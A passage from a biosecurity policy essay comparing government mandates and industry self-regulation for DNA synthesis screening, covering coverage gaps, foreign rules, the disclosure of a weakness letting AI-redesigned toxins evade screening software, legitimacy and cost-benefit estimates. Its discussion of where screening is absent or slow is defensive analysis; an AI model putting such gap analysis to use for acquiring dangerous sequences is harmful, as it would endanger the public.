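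Requiring every seller to screen would remove most of the conflict over disclosure within the United States. A list of approved suppliers would then include every lawful seller, and an attacker would have to assume that any American company might screen, even if some secretly didn't. The disagreement would continue abroad. Zakaria and colleagues treat references to screening in providers' public documents as a sign of progress, while IFP would rather attackers not know which providers screen.

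### Buyers, machines and short strands

Each approach leaves out different parts of the market.

| Part of the market | Voluntary protocol | NSTM-6 | A law such as S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately funded buyers | Reached if they use a company that screens | Not covered, although suppliers may choose to screen them | Covered |
| Benchtop machines | Left to the manufacturer | New machines bought by federally funded laboratories | Machines sold to anyone in the country |
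| Short strands | Since 2020, the IGSC has recommended screening large mixtures of them | Covered above a minimum length | Depends on the rules that officials write |
| Foreign companies | Reached if they choose to take part | Reached if they supply federally funded laboratories | Reached if they sell to Americans |

Private buyers are the largest gap in NSTM-6. NTI notes that officials are supposed to implement the policy so that it encourages screening of all orders, but the policy includes no mechanism for doing this. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

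About 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The policy therefore covers perhaps three-quarters of this research. That figure isn't comparable to the 80% target, which is a share of companies. An attacker without a federal grant can buy from any company, so NSTM-6 helps against such an attacker only if it leads suppliers to screen customers whom the policy doesn't cover.

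Benchtop synthesizers are a smaller gap today but could become a larger one. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) put their limit at DNA about 120 letters long, far too short for a whole gene, and the leading machine cost $292,000. Professional forecasters expected a machine that could make DNA 5,000 letters long by about September 2028. They expected customers worldwide to buy only about 54 such machines by 2030, with a plausible range of 11 to 172. Commercial DNA is already cheap, so many laboratories have little reason to buy such an expensive machine.

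Such small numbers are a good reason to act early, because a government can more easily reach an agreement with a few manufacturers than retrofit thousands of machines. Export controls already apply to machines designed to make sequences longer than 1,500 letters, but they don't affect domestic sales. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

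Short strands, or oligos, are the more urgent problem. Epstein and colleagues explain that American officials left them out of the 2010 guidance because they were much harder to build a pathogen from than gene-length DNA, and much harder to screen. A short strand carries less information than a gene, so it is harder to tell whether it is dangerous. Laboratory methods have since improved. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that screening only gene-length DNA is no longer a sufficient safeguard.

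Reaching 80% coverage looks much harder when oligos are included. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make oligos as make gene-length DNA, or as many as 1,000. If 160 of the 200 gene-length providers screened but only 100 of the 1,000 oligo makers did, coverage would be 260 out of 1,200, or 22%, ignoring companies that make both. IFP's target applies to every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines, but the curve it published covers only gene-length DNA ordered by mail, so 80% may not be the right figure for oligos.

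Monrad and colleagues still expect screening to work, and they are funding ways to check shorter strands. But they say screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would give it a lower priority if that happened.

### Screening rules in other countries

Three-quarters of gene-length providers are outside the United States, and few of those are legally required to screen. The table shows the status of screening rules in the places with the most developed plans and in China, which has the most gene-length providers.

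| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Biotech Act would require all companies that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids there to screen | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 covers customers, sequences and benchtop machines | Voluntary, but the government has made compulsory screening a priority |
| New Zealand | The Gene Technology Bill would create a system for approving providers, with offences for breaking the rules | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
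| China | No national screening policy | Some large companies follow the IGSC protocol |

The European proposal is the strongest of these. Hopkins reports that member states would audit providers according to their risk, and that penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. A provider with revenue of $100 million could face a penalty of $5 million, compared with a maximum of $750,000 under S. 3741. Benchtop machines would have to include screening, and companies would have to report suspicious transactions. Member states would handle enforcement, so inspections might be much stricter in one country than in another.

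Coverage depends heavily on China. If every gene-length provider in the United States, the European Union and China screened, coverage would be 69%. Reaching 80% would also require about a third of the companies elsewhere to screen. If no Chinese company screened, coverage could not exceed 67%. The MIT group didn't test any Chinese companies, which may be even more important by sales than by number, since Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that they have 40% of the world market.

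Some companies in China screen voluntarily. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major providers, belong to the IGSC, but the practices of smaller companies are much less clear. Manifund's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a funding proposal, argues that the world can't reach 80% without China and India. India has no national screening policy either.

In many poorer countries, governments haven't yet considered screening. IBBIS interviewed people in 15 African countries, and researchers there reported little or no screening by the providers they used. Zakaria and colleagues think that providers in such places may give up if they are asked to start with the most advanced screening. They recommend starting with basic sequence checks and simple questions about the customer, then adding more demanding measures as providers gain experience.

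Sentinel's model implies that these first steps would do little for security while coverage remained low. But a company that already has basic screening will find it easier to comply with a later law, so a gradual start still makes sense as long as governments don't treat it as sufficient.

### The pull of American customers

Some supporters of an American mandate hope it will get many foreign companies to screen without a treaty, because they would otherwise lose their American customers. Franz expects such a mandate to become the de facto global standard. Hopkins estimates that the United States accounts for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

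There is some evidence that this works. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. In 2024, word spread that French regulations covered certain pieces of DNA from controlled pathogens. Edison and colleagues report that adoption of screening tools then rose markedly among companies serving French researchers, including some that had previously turned down free tools. They give no figures. If France can influence its suppliers, a market as large as the United States should be able to do the same.

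A foreign company could, however, screen only its American orders. Sequence screening is cheap and automatic, so many companies would probably run it on every order. Customer checks take more staff time, so companies have more reason to limit them to orders where they are required. Companies with no American customers would have no reason to change.

If every American and European gene-length provider screens all its orders, and half of the companies elsewhere do the same to keep their American customers, coverage is 136 out of 200 providers, or 68%. That is short of the target but high enough to make a real difference in Sentinel's model. If the companies elsewhere screen only their American orders, only 36% of providers would screen an order from a buyer in a third country, even though the DNA could still be used in an attack on the United States.

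American customers also have less influence under NSTM-6 than they would under a general law, because only federally funded buyers have to use approved suppliers. Politics could reduce it further. Hopkins describes growing mistrust between the United States and China, and calls for tighter biosecurity measures aimed at Chinese providers. If Congress shut those companies out of the American market, they would have no American customers to lose, and any pressure to screen would have to come from their own government or buyers elsewhere.

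## How fast each approach sets and repairs its rules

Even a screening rule that reached every provider would eventually go out of date, because laboratory methods improve and biological AI models produce sequences that older software doesn't recognise. Critics of central coordination say governments can't keep up, and critics of distributed governance say voluntary groups leave too many companies behind. Both are largely right, because they are talking about different tasks. Making a first rule, updating its technical details, and getting every company to apply the update all take time, and an arrangement can be quick at one of these and very slow at another.

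### From advice to a purchasing rule

In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy DNA only from companies that met them. Epstein and colleagues report that officials formed a working group in June 2007, which chose voluntary guidance over legislation, partly because guidance would be easier to update as the science changed. The health department published a draft in November 2009 and the final version in October 2010, and promised to review it regularly.

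The first serious review began in 2018 and lapsed after a few meetings. The department started again in August 2020 with 25 questions for the public, issued a draft in April 2022 and finished in October 2023. The official advice left out short strands throughout the thirteen years between the two versions.

The working group had good reason to be wary of legislation, because a mistake in a statute is hard to correct. In December 2004, Congress made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, but it defined the virus so broadly that DNA companies feared the ban might also cover the related virus used in the vaccine. Two years later, the advisory board recommended repeal. The 2010 guidance was easy to change, but it stayed the same for thirteen years because nobody was required to revise it.

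Officials could move quickly when a president told them to. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the White House science office released its screening framework six months later. The framework reused parts of the guidance that the health department had just finished. The purchasing rule that the advisory board had proposed in 2006 was finally due to start on April 26, 2025.

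California acted first, passing a law in August 2022 that required its state university system to write guidance on buying DNA from companies with safeguards. Maryland had considered a stricter bill in 2021, but its sponsors withdrew it after two months. An industry group had argued that the subject needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws.

### The gap after May 2025

On May 5, 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order is mainly about dangerous gain-of-function research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that it also gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. The deadline fell in early August 2025, but the replacement, NSTM-6, came 15 months late,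 on November 5, 2026. 王 reports that officials will phase it in over 340 days, so it will take full effect in October 2027.

It was unclear what rules applied in the meantime. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the 2024 framework as still in place until officials revised it, whereas Epstein and colleagues treat the order as having rescinded it. If the order did rescind it, the voluntary 2023 guidance might have applied again, but researchers told Epstein and his co-authors that they disagreed about that too. ASPR's official web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, had a notice that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow. A university purchasing officer could have found respectable sources for treating supplier screening as required, not required, or advisable.

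This uncertainty weakened providers' reasons to invest in screening. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* had advised federally funded scientists that they would probably have to check their suppliers' compliance from April 2025. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that such customers make up about three-quarters of the American market. Providers therefore had a strong commercial reason to be ready on time.

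Suppose a small provider spent $300,000 on better screening to keep federally funded customers who brought in $20,000 a month in profit. If the rule had stayed in force, the investment would have paid for itself in 15 months. Once the rule was in doubt, those customers could buy from anyone, and a competitor that had spent nothing might lose no business. The competitor could wait until October 2027, keeping its money for another two and a half years, and then buy software that NIST had already tested. A provider that has watched this happen may reasonably wait to see whether the next rule survives before paying to comply.

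Large companies had other reasons to continue screening. The IGSC had updated its protocol in September 2024 to match the framework more closely, and its members' promises to each other didn't depend on an executive order. Distributed governance provided some continuity, mostly among companies that already took screening seriously. How many other companies postponed or reduced their screening is unknown.

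The 2024 framework would have required providers to start checking shorter sequences, down to 50 nucleotides, in October 2026. NSTM-6 sets the same length but takes full effect a year later. The delay also had a benefit, because NSTM-6 replaces providers' own assurances of compliance with federal testing, which may well justify the extra year. But officials could have avoided this tradeoff by leaving the old requirement clearly in force while they wrote the new one.

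### How screening companies repaired their software

The best example of a fast distributed response began by chance in autumn 2023. While preparing a case study for the October summit on AI and protein design, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that screening software could miss dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they took the problem directly to the chief executives and chief scientists of two large providers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, who helped them test it.

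The group then showed its paper to a few trusted people, including some in government. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, responded, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The group took its procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell those who can fix it before anyone else.

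| Date | Who learned of the weakness |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, a few officials and other trusted contacts, then the makers of screening software |
| July 2024 | Members of the IGSC, with directions for getting the updated software |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint without the sensitive details |
| October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, with more detail and a way to apply for the rest |

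RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid, which make competing screening software, all contributed to the project, as did IBBIS. Jacob Beal updated RTX BBN's program. The group tested four tools but identified them only by number in the published results, so outsiders can't tell which did best.

On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had a fix within one or two weeks. The team then extended its tests from one protein to 72 to see whether the fix worked more generally, and revised the software further. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the team and its partners worked confidentially on the tests and fixes for ten months.

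*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that some tools couldn't reliably detect the redesigned sequences at first, but that after the updates the tools detected an average of 97% of those most likely to work like the originals. Nobody made the proteins in that study, so computer predictions determined which sequences counted as most likely to work. The Tech notes that no one knows how many of the proteins would actually have been toxic. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the most recent versions of the tools performed well, although some did better than others.

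### Deciding what to publish

The team took much less time to repair the software than to decide what to say about it. Wittmann estimated that the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some experts wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others thought the team should share nothing. The description in the first submission was vague, partly on purpose, and *Science* rejected it because nobody could have reproduced the work from it.

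The team adopted a form of managed access, sorting its data and code into tiers by how much they might help an attacker and giving the sensitive tiers to IBBIS. Scientists who want this material must provide their name, affiliation and purpose, and sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and must give reasons for any refusal, to which the applicant can respond. IBBIS can release material once the risk has passed, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

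An endowment pays indefinitely for the arrangement that guards one study's data, so this arrangement has more secure funding than IBBIS's own screening program, the Common Mechanism.

During the long deliberation, developers outside the project couldn't easily test their own software against the problem because they hadn't heard of it. But much of the delay came from having no procedure to follow. The next team can copy the procedure this project used, and IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers.

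### Three different speeds

The dates show how much the comparison depends on which task one measures.

| Task | Government | Companies and scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Making a first rule | More than three years for the 2010 guidance; six months for the 2024 framework | 19 months from a trade association's first workshop to its 2009 code |
| Updating the technical details | 13 years between versions of the guidance | Up to two weeks for the first software fix; eight years before the IGSC first revised its protocol |
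| Getting everyone to apply the update | Almost 21 years from the first proposal of a purchasing rule to full effect in October 2027 | Nine months to notify consortium members, with no power over anyone else |

Neither approach is clearly faster at setting a first rule. Companies finished their codes in November 2009, about a year before the government issued its final guidance in 2010. However, a consortium that seven companies formed in 2006 depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Officials can work much faster than they did in 2010 if they have a deadline and existing work to build on.

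Distributed groups are best at updating technical details. The people who found the weakness in 2023 knew whom to call, and those people could change their own software without asking permission. Companies have also corrected a bad standard quickly. In the summer of 2009, GENEART and DNA2.0 proposed a cheaper form of screening that left out human experts. According to Epstein and colleagues, the two companies withdrew it by September after critics objected that it was less effective than what many firms already did. Since 2017, the IGSC's protocol has called for annual updates to its database of regulated pathogens. But the protocol itself has been revised slowly, which suggests that companies fix specific technical problems much faster than they renegotiate their obligations to each other.

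They are slowest at getting everyone to apply a fix. Most of the world's providers don't belong to the consortium. A company outside it might have received the update from its software vendor without knowing why. A company that had written its own software had to hear the news and decide to act on it, and one that didn't screen at all had nothing to update.

The delay in installing a fix can matter far more than the time it takes to write one. Suppose vendors write a fix in half a month, 80% of providers install it a month later, and the other 20% take two years. The average provider is then exposed for 0.5 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 24) = 6.1 months. Writing the fix twice as fast would save about a week, while getting the slow providers to install it within six months would save 3.6 months. An attacker who could identify the slowest providers would have the full two years to exploit the flaw.

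Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-team tests by 2030. Such tests are a good way to measure whether updates are reaching companies, since a provider with old software should fail. A government can require companies to pass one in order to do business. People would still have to do the work of complying, and Kevin Esvelt told *Science* that NSTM-6 will add a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers.

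### Remedies for slow government

S. 3741, the Senate bill, would let officials add sequences to the list provisionally before a full review. This would help when scientists discover a new hazard, but it would have done little about the 2023 weakness. Most of the proteins in that study were redesigned versions of toxins that governments already controlled, so the software had to change.

NSTM-6 gives NIST responsibility for both the list and the algorithm, so NIST could respond to problems with either. However, federal testing could slow down software repairs, which are now the fastest part of the system. If a screener had to wait for NIST to verify every change, a two-week repair could easily take several months. It would be better to let screeners install an urgent fix immediately and have NIST test it afterwards. NIST could also set a deadline for installing the fix, which would address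 a delay that voluntary groups can't.

The bill's second remedy is to review the rules at least every two years. NSTM-6 requires a review at least every four years, according to NTI. For a problem that appears at a random time, the average wait for the next review would be one year with reviews every two years and two years with reviews every four. Any new rule would then have to be written, and the last revision of the guidance took three years and two months from the first public questions to the final text. At that pace, the average wait for a new rule would be about four years under the bill and five under NSTM-6, so faster revisions would help more than more frequent reviews.

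Setting a deadline also doesn't ensure that officials will meet it. The 2010 guidance came with a promise of regular review, and officials missed the deadline in the 2025 order by more than a year. Congress could greatly reduce the harm from a missed deadline by keeping each rule in force until its replacement takes effect. This would require no funding and would have prevented most of the confusion of 2025 and 2026.

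The third remedy is to leave the technical standards to NIST, which can revise them without a new law or presidential policy. NIST led the American delegation that worked on an international standard for DNA synthesis, published in 2024, and its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a programme it already runs on the subject. Its record on deadlines is less encouraging. Epstein and colleagues report that NIST had delivered none of the screening specifications, best practices and ways to check compliance requested in President Biden's order when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, nearly 15 months after it was issued. The Department of Homeland Security hadn't delivered its stress tests either.

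NSTM-6 allows only 340 days for NIST to write standards and test screeners, and for suppliers to qualify. If the standards take 200 days, 140 remain for testing and qualification. That might be possible with enough staff, but the policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding, and Congress is also slow to provide money. As introduced, H.R. 3029 would have authorised $5 million a year for NIST's screening work from 2026, according to the text on congress.wiki, but the version that reached the Senate moved the first year to 2027. The introduced text also takes the $5 million out of the total authorised for NIST's laboratories, so other research might have to shrink.

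Delegating to NIST lets officials change a technical detail without issuing a new policy, but it doesn't provide the staff to do that work. If funding ran out, scientists would still have to buy from approved suppliers while the tests behind that approval went out of date. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium could in principle supply standards in the meantime, but its funding is no more secure.

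### Less time to respond

Governments may have less time to respond to the next weakness than they had after 2010, though nobody can say exactly how much. AI agents can now do more of the work that used to require a specialist, including running biological design tools. Better assembly methods have made some older assumptions about which DNA orders are safe less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that American biosecurity tools haven't kept pace with technology. If a rule takes three years to revise, regulators now have to anticipate much more change than they did in 2010.

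The next software repair may also be harder than the one in 2023, when the developers could adjust programs they already had. Wittmann and colleagues expect those programs to become less effective as AI design improves, and call for a new kind that predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known hazards. Early versions exist, but none is ready for everyday use, and no emergency procedure can produce such software in two weeks if the underlying research hasn't been done.

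James Diggans of Twist would like someone to repeat the 2023 study every six months. When he said this in October 2025, the AI tools in the study were already two years old. With regular tests, finding a weakness would no longer depend on somebody preparing for a conference. The tests would also show when adjusting existing software was no longer enough, giving developers some warning before they needed a replacement.

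Defenders could also start repairs earlier. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS wants AI developers to tell screening companies about a new risk before publishing the work that reveals it. If a repair takes two weeks, a month's notice would give vendors time to write and test it, although many providers would need longer to install it.

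## Who may decide, and who bears the cost

When two Microsoft scientists found that screening software could miss proteins that AI had redesigned, a small group of researchers, executives and officials decided what to tell everyone else and when. They seem to have decided well, but almost none of them were elected, and the people an attack might have harmed had no part in the decision.

A claim to authority over such decisions can rest on at least three grounds. Elected governments answer to voters, who can remove them. Scientists and companies have expertise. And people who have agreed to a rule have some obligation to follow it, whoever wrote it.

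| Ground | Central rule | Self-rule by scientists and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Elected authority | Strong for a statute, weaker for an executive order, absent for people abroad | None of its own |
| Expertise | Officials must hire or borrow it | Strong on the science, often weak on security |
| Consent of those affected | Elections, plus consultations that mostly reach people who buy or sell DNA | Members agree to the rules, but nobody asks the public |

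Both approaches do badly on consent. A pandemic could reach almost anyone, but most people don't know that companies decide every day whether to ship a piece of a dangerous virus.

### Asilomar and the letter of 2006

The scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed on precautions for their own laboratories, and the NIH issued its Guidelines the following year. Many scientists still regard the meeting as a model of responsible self-governance.

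Synthetic biologists planned to vote on safety and security resolutions at Synthetic Biology 2.0, a conference in Berkeley in May 2006. Thirty-eight organisations asked them to withdraw the plan. *An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* (Sciences Citoyennes, 2006) reproduces their letter in full and lists the signatories, who included Greenpeace International, Friends of the Earth International, an international union of food and farm workers, and groups from Ecuador, Brazil, Peru, Pakistan and India.

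The signatories complained that the scientists at Asilomar had discussed only safety, explicitly excluding wider social, economic and ethical questions. They believed self-regulation had then pre-empted public debate and delayed proper laws. They wanted society to discuss who would own and control synthetic biology, as well as how to keep it away from terrorists. They also said science had become much more commercial since 1975, so self-governance could now look like an industry policing itself. In ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006), Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK said that scientists creating new life forms "cannot be allowed to act as judge and jury".

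The complaint about the agenda is the strongest of these. Knowing which genes are dangerous doesn't qualify a virologist to decide who should profit from the technology, or whether safety is the only question worth asking. The claim that Asilomar prevented government action goes too far, since the NIH Guidelines followed within about a year. But the Guidelines don't bind institutions without federal funding, so the critics were right that oversight was incomplete.

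The signatories, including Greenpeace, were not elected either, and a coalition of campaigners may represent the public no better than a conference of biologists does. But they were asking for a wider debate and did not claim to settle the matter themselves.

Little wider dialogue followed. ETC Group (2007) complained a year later that it hadn't happened, and reported that the scientists had quietly dropped the plan after the letter. ETC Group was a party to the dispute, and the scientists may have had other reasons. *Policing ourselves* (2006), in *Nature*, took the conference as evidence that the field needed standards and controls. DNA companies issued the codes that followed in 2009.

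Zhang, Marris and Rose (2011), in *The Transnational Governance of Synthetic Biology*, offer a more careful version of the critics' argument. They accept that scientists should answer to their own professions, but also want them to be accountable to "all those who may be affected". They noticed that several official reports on synthetic biology all begin with the technical facts, move on to regulatory issues and then ethical concerns, and end with an open-ended call for public involvement, which means that experts decide what the problem is before anyone consults the public.

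Zhang and her co-authors think that no single body could oversee the whole field, let alone control it, and that governance has to work with many groups at once. They propose an "art of governance" that adapts as the science changes. This is appealing but hard to apply, because it gives no test for when officials have consulted enough people and should make a decision.

Scientists discussed the subject again at the 2025 anniversary conference, after which more than 100 researchers endorsed the call for controls on biological data. Their request deserves serious attention because they would bear some of the burden of restricting their own field's data. But it is evidence of expert opinion, not public consent. Like the precautions of 1975, it addresses a hazard but not questions of ownership.

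### The limits of an elected mandate

An elected government has the best claim to make rules that bind everyone, but the strength of that claim depends on how it makes them. Presidents Biden and Trump were both elected and had the right to set screening policy, but Biden could make his policy and Trump could replace it without a vote in Congress. A statute needs the agreement of both houses and usually the president, so more elected representatives have to support it, and repealing it requires the same agreement. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would regulate screening by statute. California's Assembly Bill 1864 seeks similar requirements within the state, according to The Scientist.

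Officials can also ask for public comment before writing a rule. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* describes the comments that American officials received on their screening guidance. Most didn't describe screening as an undue burden, but many said the greatest cost was the expert staff who review false alarms. To reduce that work, officials added a recommendation that customers tell the provider when an order contains a sequence of concern and send proof of their legitimacy with it. A public record of comments also lets outsiders see who asked for what.

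Such consultations mostly reach people who already know the subject. Britain's science department (DSIT) and RAND Europe, for example, have surveyed users of synthetic DNA on screening policy. These users are the right people to ask about delays and paperwork, but they are no better placed than anyone else to say how much pandemic risk the public should accept.

Secrecy makes consent even harder. IFP wants to keep attackers from knowing which providers screen orders, which does little harm to honest customers. Keeping the criteria for refusing an order secret is more serious. One remedy is to let customers appeal to independent reviewers who can read the confidential criteria, as has been proposed for pathogen data.

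A national rule can also bind people who had no part in choosing the government that wrote it. Hopkins thinks American market-access rules may spread screening abroad. If they do, a biologist in Kenya who orders from a German company could have to answer questions that American officials wrote, despite having no vote in the United States or Germany. Industry self-regulation wouldn't give this biologist a vote either, since the voting members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium are companies. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards, which experts from other countries help to write, and this would give foreign scientists at least an indirect voice.

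Under NSTM-6, one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. If a junior scientist uses a personal credit card to buy a $100 gene from an unlisted company, hundreds of colleagues who never heard of the purchase could lose their grants. The justification is that the university receives the federal money and can control how its laboratories spend it. This is a good reason to hold the university responsible for orders that go through its own purchasing system, but a poor one when it had no reasonable way to detect the purchase. Officials could keep most of the deterrent by reserving the heaviest penalties for universities that had no proper controls or ignored earlier violations.

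### Large firms and small rivals

Regulatory capture could turn a safety rule into a barrier to competition. Suppose a rule requires every DNA company to employ a biosecurity officer at $150,000 a year. A company with 500,000 orders a year would pay 30 cents an order, while one with 5,000 would pay $30. The large company might lobby for it even if the rule did nothing for security.

ARI thinks this is unlikely in DNA synthesis. Four companies (Integrated DNA Technologies, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk market, where economies of scale already keep newcomers out. Dozens of smaller companies make long or difficult sequences, and for them screening is a small part of a high price. If a specialist charges $2,000 for a sequence, even the $30 in the example adds only 1.5%. Free screening tools reduce the cost further, and many companies already have to screen because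 they serve federally funded customers.

ARI answers the concern about price well, but its other argument, that fierce competition among the four large companies would make capture difficult, is weaker. Companies can compete for customers and still share an interest in a rule that hurts smaller rivals. ARI also campaigns for a mandate. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) is more cautious and predicts heavier relative burdens for smaller firms and research groups if officials design the rules badly.

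ARI suggests a lighter requirement for start-ups that work closely with each customer on a difficult order. They could document the checks they already make. This seems fair as long as the exception stays narrow, because voluntary screening has been least consistent among small companies.

Self-regulation doesn't avoid the problem of industry influence, because the companies in a private consortium write the standard themselves. A company that wants to influence a government standard has to persuade officials, who may also hear from its rivals and from the public.

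### Who pays for the experts

Much of the expertise on the distributed side depends on philanthropy, and very few donors provide a large part of the money. Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial that tested whether chatbots help novices in the laboratory and RAND Europe's cost-benefit analysis, and it paid for a confidential study of how well DNA providers screen. Its staff wrote IFP's guide and helped build the model behind the 80% coverage target. One donor has therefore helped produce evidence on how serious the threat is, how well present safeguards work, how much screening the world needs, and what a legal requirement would be worth.

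There is no sign that this money has bought particular results. The null result of the trial with novices was inconvenient for an organisation that funds safeguards. RAND Europe discloses the gift and explains which assumptions would make screening a waste of money.

Donors probably have more influence over which questions researchers ask. A foundation that worries about pandemics has reason to pay for a study of whether DNA providers would catch an attacker. It has less reason to pay for a study of how many vaccine projects have been delayed by the screening of harmless DNA orders, and such evidence is scarce. A donor can also change its priorities without explaining the change to voters. Core work such as maintaining the list of dangerous sequences would be safer with several funders, including governments. Too much government money can create distrust as well, which is why SecureDNA's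 developers refused it.

Private organisations also help shape central rules. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a record of a question in the British Parliament, shows that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, belongs to a government advisory panel on engineering biology. In January 2026, officials invited CLTR to present its own economic case for screening. The following month, the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the government would keep monitoring its voluntary guidance. CLTR evidently had access to officials, but the government did not immediately commit to making screening mandatory.

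### What a mandate would cost

The British estimate of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent on screening comes from CLTR's December 2025 analysis. RAND Europe later adapted the same model for the European Union and estimated about €6 for every €1. The RAND Europe study sets out the assumptions in detail, but because it shares a model with CLTR's analysis, it doesn't independently confirm the British estimate.

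The model estimates the chances that a biological disaster occurs, that a DNA order in the EU causes it, and that screening prevents it. Multiplying these chances by the harm gives the expected benefit. Most of the 200-plus inputs are uncertain, so RAND Europe ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table shows the average results for three policies, in millions of euros a year over ten years.

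| | Voluntary guidance | Condition of EU funding | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to public authorities | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Cost to DNA providers | 8 | 37 | 270 |
| Researchers' compliance costs | 17 | 34 | 69 |
| Lost or delayed research | 1 | 51 | 310 |
| Total cost | 38 | 140 | 660 |
| Total benefit | 180 | 920 | 4,100 |
| Share of attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |

The funding condition, which resembles NSTM-6, gives slightly more benefit per euro than a law. But moving from the condition to the law adds about €3.2 billion in benefits and €520 million in costs, a ratio of about six to one. RAND Europe's summary puts the law's net benefit at €4.6 billion a year, although its detailed results give that figure only for 2036. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion.

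The estimated benefit of screening depends nearly entirely on the chance of a pandemic. RAND Europe assumes a chance of about 1% a year for an event as harmful as COVID-19, somewhat below the 1.5% in a survey of experts. Such an event would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. At a middle value of €20 trillion, the expected loss is €200 billion a year. The estimated benefit of a legal screening requirement in 2027 is €2.9 billion. Even if all of that came from preventing pandemics, screening would have to avert only about 1.5% of the expected loss.

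This leaves a lot of room for error. The law would fail the test if the annual chance were below 0.06%, or if fewer than 20% of those it covers complied. About 7% of the simulations ended in a net loss, mostly because they drew a low value for the risk. The expert forecasts could be badly wrong, but they would have to be more than ten times too high to reverse the result.

About 44% of the benefit comes from preventing accidents rather than attacks. RAND Europe assumes that screening would stop almost all accidents in laboratories without approval to handle dangerous pathogens. But a provider that flags an order from an honest but careless scientist may well ship it once the scientist proves a legitimate purpose, and the accident can then still happen. If screening prevented no accidents, the benefit of a law would fall but still be about €3.50 for every €1 of cost.

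Public authorities would pay only about 3% of the costs, while DNA companies and researchers would pay nearly all the rest. If the companies passed on all their costs, the total cost of ordering DNA would rise by about 20%. Synthetic DNA usually takes up less than 1% of a research budget, so a laboratory that spends €4,000 of its €500,000 budget on DNA would pay €800 more. A start-up that spends a fifth of its budget on DNA would need 4% more money. Since the whole population benefits, the public could reasonably pay a larger share, perhaps by funding free tools and expert help for small companies.

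### Checking a customer by hand and with AI

The most expensive part of screening is finding out who the customer is. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* compared five AI models with two people on 41 customer profiles. Both checked whether the customer worked at the stated institution, whether the institution did life sciences research, whether the email address belonged to the institution, and whether the customer or the institution was on a sanctions list. They also looked for earlier work related to the order.

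The people took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04 at $54 an hour. When the best AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed it, the same job took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18. The model correctly decided whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the people. With only 41 profiles, a real difference of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

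The person's time accounts for $1.08 of the $1.18, so even a free AI model could save only another ten cents unless it also made the decision, which the researchers advise against. They tested people with verifiable careers rather than practised impostors, and most of the AI systems did poorly in one small trial with a deceptive customer. One of the researchers works for the screening company Aclid. The models date from before November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

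Neither price includes writing to the customer, waiting for an answer and checking the documents that come back. This may be why the study also cites an estimate of £73 for investigating a flagged order. RAND Europe assumes €100, though some companies told it they pay about $20. For a provider that flags 2,000 orders a year, AI would reduce the cost of gathering information from about $28,000 to $2,400, but fully investigating those orders at €100 each would cost €200,000. A mandate could therefore still be expensive if every flagged order led to a long correspondence.

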